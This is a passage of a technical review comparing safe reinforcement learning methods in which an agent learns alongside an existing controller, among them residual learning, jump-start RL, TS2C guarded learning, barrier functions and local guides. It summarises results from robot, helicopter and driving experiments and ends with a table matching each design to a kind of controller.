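Many training attempts must have failed, about 80 with the ball and 190 with the package if the success rate rose steadily. A missed grasp does no damage, so these weren't failures in the sense used for the helicopter. A person reset the scene after each attempt and marked whether it had succeeded. Force sensors in the robot's wrists enforced safety limits, and a separate program kept the robot from hitting itself. Ankile and colleagues don't report how often these protections intervened, so their results are better evidence of how quickly the robot learned than of how safely it did.

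García and Shafie's walking experiment with the NAO robot is better evidence about safety, because they compared how often the robot fell under different methods.

Keeping the controller seemed to make the humanoid's movements gentler. Policies trained without it became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. The controller also limits what the agent can learn, and Ankile and colleagues say their method can't discover fundamentally different strategies.

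PI-SRL can move further from the controller than a residual agent can. Suppose the best setting for one of the helicopter's controls is 0.5 away from the controller's, and the correction can't exceed 0.1. A residual agent could get at most a fifth of the way there. PI-SRL could cover the whole distance in small steps, because each change builds on the last successful one. The limit on the correction makes residual learning more predictable, but less useful when the controller is far from optimal.

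A simulated comparison also suggests that imitating successful attempts isn't enough, since training the controller this way barely improved it. Ankile and colleagues think the controller mostly lacked precision, which is hard to gain without estimating which actions are better.

*HiL-ResRL* (2026) uses the same design, in which the agent learns a correction to a controller trained on demonstrations, but lets a person intervene during training.

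### A correction that made the worst case worse

*Safe residual reinforcement learning for helicopter aerial refueling* (Jayarathne, Paternain and Mishra, 2023) also applies residual learning, to a simulated helicopter with an existing flight controller. The helicopter has to connect a probe to a basket that a tanker aircraft trails on a hose. The air around the two aircraft moves the basket in ways that are difficult to build into a conventional controller.

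Instead of simply adding the correction, they use a weighted mixture:

u = βu_r + (1 − β)u_c

The controller's command is u_c and the agent's is u_r. The weight β is 0.1 at the start and rises to 0.9 near the basket, where the controller's model is least accurate. (With the published constants, β would stay at 0.1 until the probe was about 2.7 metres past the basket. One of the signs is probably a misprint, since reversing it would raise β about 2.7 metres before the basket, as the text describes.)

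Jayarathne and colleagues trained the agent on a simplified helicopter model, partly because they couldn't avoid crashes while training on the full one. They then tested it on the full model in 100 simulated dockings:

| Method | Mean docking error | Standard deviation | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 0.324 m | 0.117 m | 0.551 m |
| Controller and agent | 0.246 m | 0.214 m | 1.334 m |
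| Controller and agent, trained with a safety constraint | 0.307 m | 0.279 m | 1.140 m |

The agent reduced the mean error by 24 per cent but more than doubled the largest error. The existing controller may therefore be the better choice for a helicopter flying close behind another aircraft.

The safety constraint was meant to give the helicopter a 99 per cent probability of not overshooting. It held on the simplified model but not on the full one. The constrained version's mean error is only 0.017 metres lower than the controller's, and the 95 per cent interval for that difference is about ±0.06 metres, so it may be no more accurate than the controller.

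On the simplified model, the unconstrained agent's mean error was only 0.015 metres, so the main problem was the difference between the two models. A good controller doesn't prevent this problem if the agent learns its corrections on an inaccurate model of the helicopter.

### Letting the controller start each episode

If the controller won't be available after training, the agent has to learn to act without it. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), the controller acts for the first h steps of an episode and the agent acts for the rest. At first, h covers the whole episode. It is reduced whenever the two together perform well enough, until the agent acts alone from the start.

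This works best when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose a robot has to make 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row, and any mistake ends the attempt. Random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. If the controller makes the first 19 choices correctly, the agent needs an average of two attempts to find the last one. It can then work backwards through the 19th choice, the 18th, and so on, learning all 20 in about 40 attempts.

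The proof by Uchendu and colleagues requires the controller to visit the states that an optimal policy would visit, but it can choose poor actions in those states.

They tested this by varying the number of demonstrations used to train the controller. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick a particular object from a table:

| Demonstrations | Success by imitation alone | Success with start-up guidance |
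|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 54% |
| 200 | 16% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 48% | 55% |

The quality of the imitation barely affected the final result. But in a medium-sized maze where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal, the score depended heavily on the amount of training data. The agent scored 0 out of 100 with recordings of 1,000 steps, 16.7 with 10,000, 86.7 with 100,000 and 91.1 with a million. Without start-up guidance, the same learning algorithm scored 0, 0.1, 32.8 and 92.8 with the same amounts of data.

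A likely explanation is that even a clumsy grasping policy moves the arm towards the objects, while a robot that gets stuck near the entrance of a maze never reaches the useful states. With a million recorded steps, the algorithm could already solve the maze, so start-up guidance did not help.

An engineer could instead copy the controller into the agent and continue training from there, but this can fail. When Uchendu and colleagues gave an agent a reasonably good policy but untrained value estimates, the policy soon got worse because the estimates gave it bad feedback. PI-SRL avoids this by estimating the values before it explores.

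Start-up guidance offers little protection against crashes. If h is 5,900 in the helicopter task, an inexperienced agent flies the last ten seconds alone, and the controller can't take over again. Like π-reuse, start-up guidance also helps less when a task has no distant goal. The main experiments were simulated and measured success, not damage. A bad controller can even make learning slower than it would be with random exploration. For example, a controller that stands still in a maze wastes the early part of every episode.

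### Taking over when the agent's action looks bad

In guarded learning, the agent can act from the first step, but the controller can overrule it at any time. A simple version intervenes whenever the agent's action differs too much from the controller's. This prevents many mistakes but also improvements. If the controller always follows slow cars, it will intervene whenever the agent tries to overtake one.

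Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, compare expected results instead. In their algorithm, TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), the controller takes over in state s if

V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a) > ε

V_c(s) is the expected return if the controller acts from state s onward. Q_c(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and the controller acts after that. Suppose V_c(s) is 50 and ε is 2. The controller takes over if the agent's action would reduce the expected return to 46. If the action would reduce it only to 49, the agent may continue, even if the controller would have chosen a very different action.

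Several neural networks estimate these values. The controller also takes over when their estimates disagree too much, because the agent has probably reached an unfamiliar state. TS2C checks both whether the state is familiar and whether the action looks good, while PR-SRL checks only whether the state is familiar. The agent also receives a penalty just before each takeover, so it learns to need fewer of them. After training, the agent acts without the controller.

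To test the effect of a weak controller, Xue and colleagues saved a driving policy at three stages of its training and used the high-, medium- and low-performing versions as controllers. The agents trained on 100 simulated road scenes and were tested on 50 new ones. Within 200,000 steps, agents using TS2C learned to drive well with any of the three controllers. Two earlier methods did much worse with the medium- and low-performing ones. TS2C also led to fewer crashes and lane departures in total during training. These results are averages over only four training runs, but they are among the clearest evidence that an agent can become better than the weak controller it learned from.

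TS2C's guarantee limits how much worse the agent and controller together can do than the controller alone. Its limit on crashes starts from the controller's crash rate, so if the controller is dangerous, the guarantee allows the agent to be dangerous too. The claim that TS2C provides safety "without being affected by the teacher's own performance" is therefore too strong.

The takeover rule could also block some improvements. Q_c assumes that the controller takes over after one action by the agent. If a useful manoeuvre needs several steps and the controller can't finish it, the first step will look bad even if the agent could have completed the rest. A larger ε would allow more of these manoeuvres, but also more mistakes.

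The value networks also need data before the agent starts, so the controller first drives with random noise added to its actions, which is risky on a real machine.

### Training a guide that knows only about safety

Sometimes an engineer has a simulator but no controller. For this case, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, first train a guide in the simulator. The guide receives no reward for doing the eventual task. It learns to keep a separate safety cost below a limit, and it gets a bonus for moving to states far from its current one so that it doesn't stand still.

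A second agent, the student, then learns the real task. The guide collects the first data, and the student learns to imitate the guide while its own behaviour is unreliable. The guide's influence fades as training continues, so the final policy doesn't need it. The same guide can help with several tasks because it never learned the goal of any one task.

The guide may cause any number of accidents in the simulator, but it behaves safely in the real task only if the simulator represents the dangers accurately, which the proof by Yang and colleagues assumes. As in constrained learning, "safe" means only that the expected cost stays below a limit.

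### Changing the agent's action as little as possible

A controller that takes over completely may discard a good action because of a small fault. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) reverses the order used in residual learning. The agent proposes an action first, and a safety controller then adds the smallest correction that keeps the machine within safe limits.

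The method measures the remaining safety margin with a function h, which is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge. The next state must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

where η is between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot must stay within 20 metres of its base and is now 15 metres away. Its margin is 5 metres. With η at 0.2, the margin after the next step must be at least 4 metres, so the robot can move out to 16 metres. If the agent's action would take it to 17, the safety controller reduces the movement by one metre. At 19 metres from the base, the robot can move out only another 0.2 metres. It therefore slows down as it approaches the limit, which avoids the late takeovers that probably caused some of PI-SRL's crashes.

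To calculate the correction, the safety controller has to predict the next state. A black-box controller like the helicopter's can't do this, so the engineer must supply a model of how the machine moves. The model can be rough, because the program learns the model's errors from data and allows for the remaining uncertainty. If the motors aren't strong enough to satisfy the rule, the safety controller can only keep the violation as small as possible.

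Cheng and colleagues also include earlier corrections in later versions of the policy. Otherwise the agent might keep proposing the same unsafe action and rely on the safety controller to fix it. They report that the method stayed safe throughout learning in two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and following another car.

### Trusting the controller in only part of the state space

Some controllers are reliable only in certain situations, such as one that balances a pole well when it is nearly upright, or an emergency routine that steers away from a wall. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (Daoudi, Robu and colleagues, 2023) uses such a controller only where someone has marked it as reliable. Elsewhere, the agent follows its own policy.

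Within the marked region, the simplest rule always uses the controller's action. The agent can then never improve on the controller there. Their own method, PAG (Perturbed Action Guided), adds a learned correction:

a = a_c + βξ, where ξ is between −Φ and Φ

This is residual learning restricted to one region. For safety tasks, β starts at 0 and then rises towards 1, so the controller acts alone in the region at first. The limit Φ sets how far the agent can depart from the controller's action. The controller stays in use after training.

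Daoudi and colleagues tested three tasks in which the controller helped the agent reach a goal and three in which it kept the agent away from danger. The controllers were deliberately weak. In one task, the agent had to push a block into a gap and cross it, and the controller could only push the block, at a fifth of the normal speed. Scores measure performance over the whole of training, with 1 for an agent that matches the best result from the start. These are the averages for each group of tasks:

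| Method | Controller leads towards a goal | Controller avoids danger |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Controller always acts in its region | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Controller with a learned correction | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Giving the controller full authority was very useful when it prevented accidents, but on average it didn't help the agent reach a goal. The learned correction helped in both cases, though it wasn't always better than learning alone. In a task where a point had to reach a small target, the learned correction and learning alone both scored 0.72, and the agent that strictly followed the controller scored 0.63.

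In the safety tasks, the agent avoided the forbidden areas throughout training when Φ was suitable, but not when Φ was too large. The experiments averaged only five runs, so they can't rule out rare violations.

The marked region also has to begin early enough. In one task, a cart had to swing up a pole without moving more than 1.9 units from the centre of its track. The emergency routine pushed the cart back with full force as soon as it was 0.2 units from the centre. When Daoudi and colleagues delayed the takeover, the cart went past the limit even though the controller had full control in the region. A controller can reliably stop a slow cart near the edge but fail to stop a fast one, so the region should depend on speed as well as position.

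The method assumes that the engineer already knows where the controller is reliable. PR-SRL doesn't need this knowledge, because it hands over control wherever the agent lacks experience. But if the controller is reliable in only part of the state space, PR-SRL may call it in states where it is useless. The recovery tests described earlier could give the engineer a first estimate of where the controller is reliable, by recording the states from which it usually recovers and those from which it doesn't.

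### Matching the design to the controller

The first question is whether the agent can practise where failures are harmless. Start-up guidance leaves it unprotected at the end of each episode, and a local guide does so outside the marked region. On a machine that can't survive a crash, both methods need a simulator or another safeguard.

Residual learning is a poor choice if the controller can't run on the finished machine, for example because it needs a computer too heavy for the helicopter to carry. The agent learns only a correction to the controller's action, so it still needs the controller. Ankile and colleagues suggest training a new policy to imitate the combined output of the controller and the correction. The new policy could then run without the old controller, but it would need its own safety tests.

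An occasionally unsafe controller is the hardest case, because residual learning uses it at every step and a local guide or guarded agent relies on it at the most dangerous steps. TS2C coped well with weak controllers in a driving simulator, but that result doesn't justify using one on a real road.

| Controller | Design to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Safe but slow | Residual learning with a small limit on the correction | The better policy should be close to the controller's. If it isn't, PR-SRL leaves more room to improve. |
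| Good only locally | A local guide with a learned correction | Someone must know where the controller is reliable, and the agent needs protection elsewhere. |
| Occasionally unsafe | Guarded learning with value estimates, in a simulator only | The controller needs repair before anyone uses it as a fallback on a real machine. |
| No longer available after training | Start-up guidance in a simulator, or a guide whose influence fades | The learned policy must pass its safety tests without help. |
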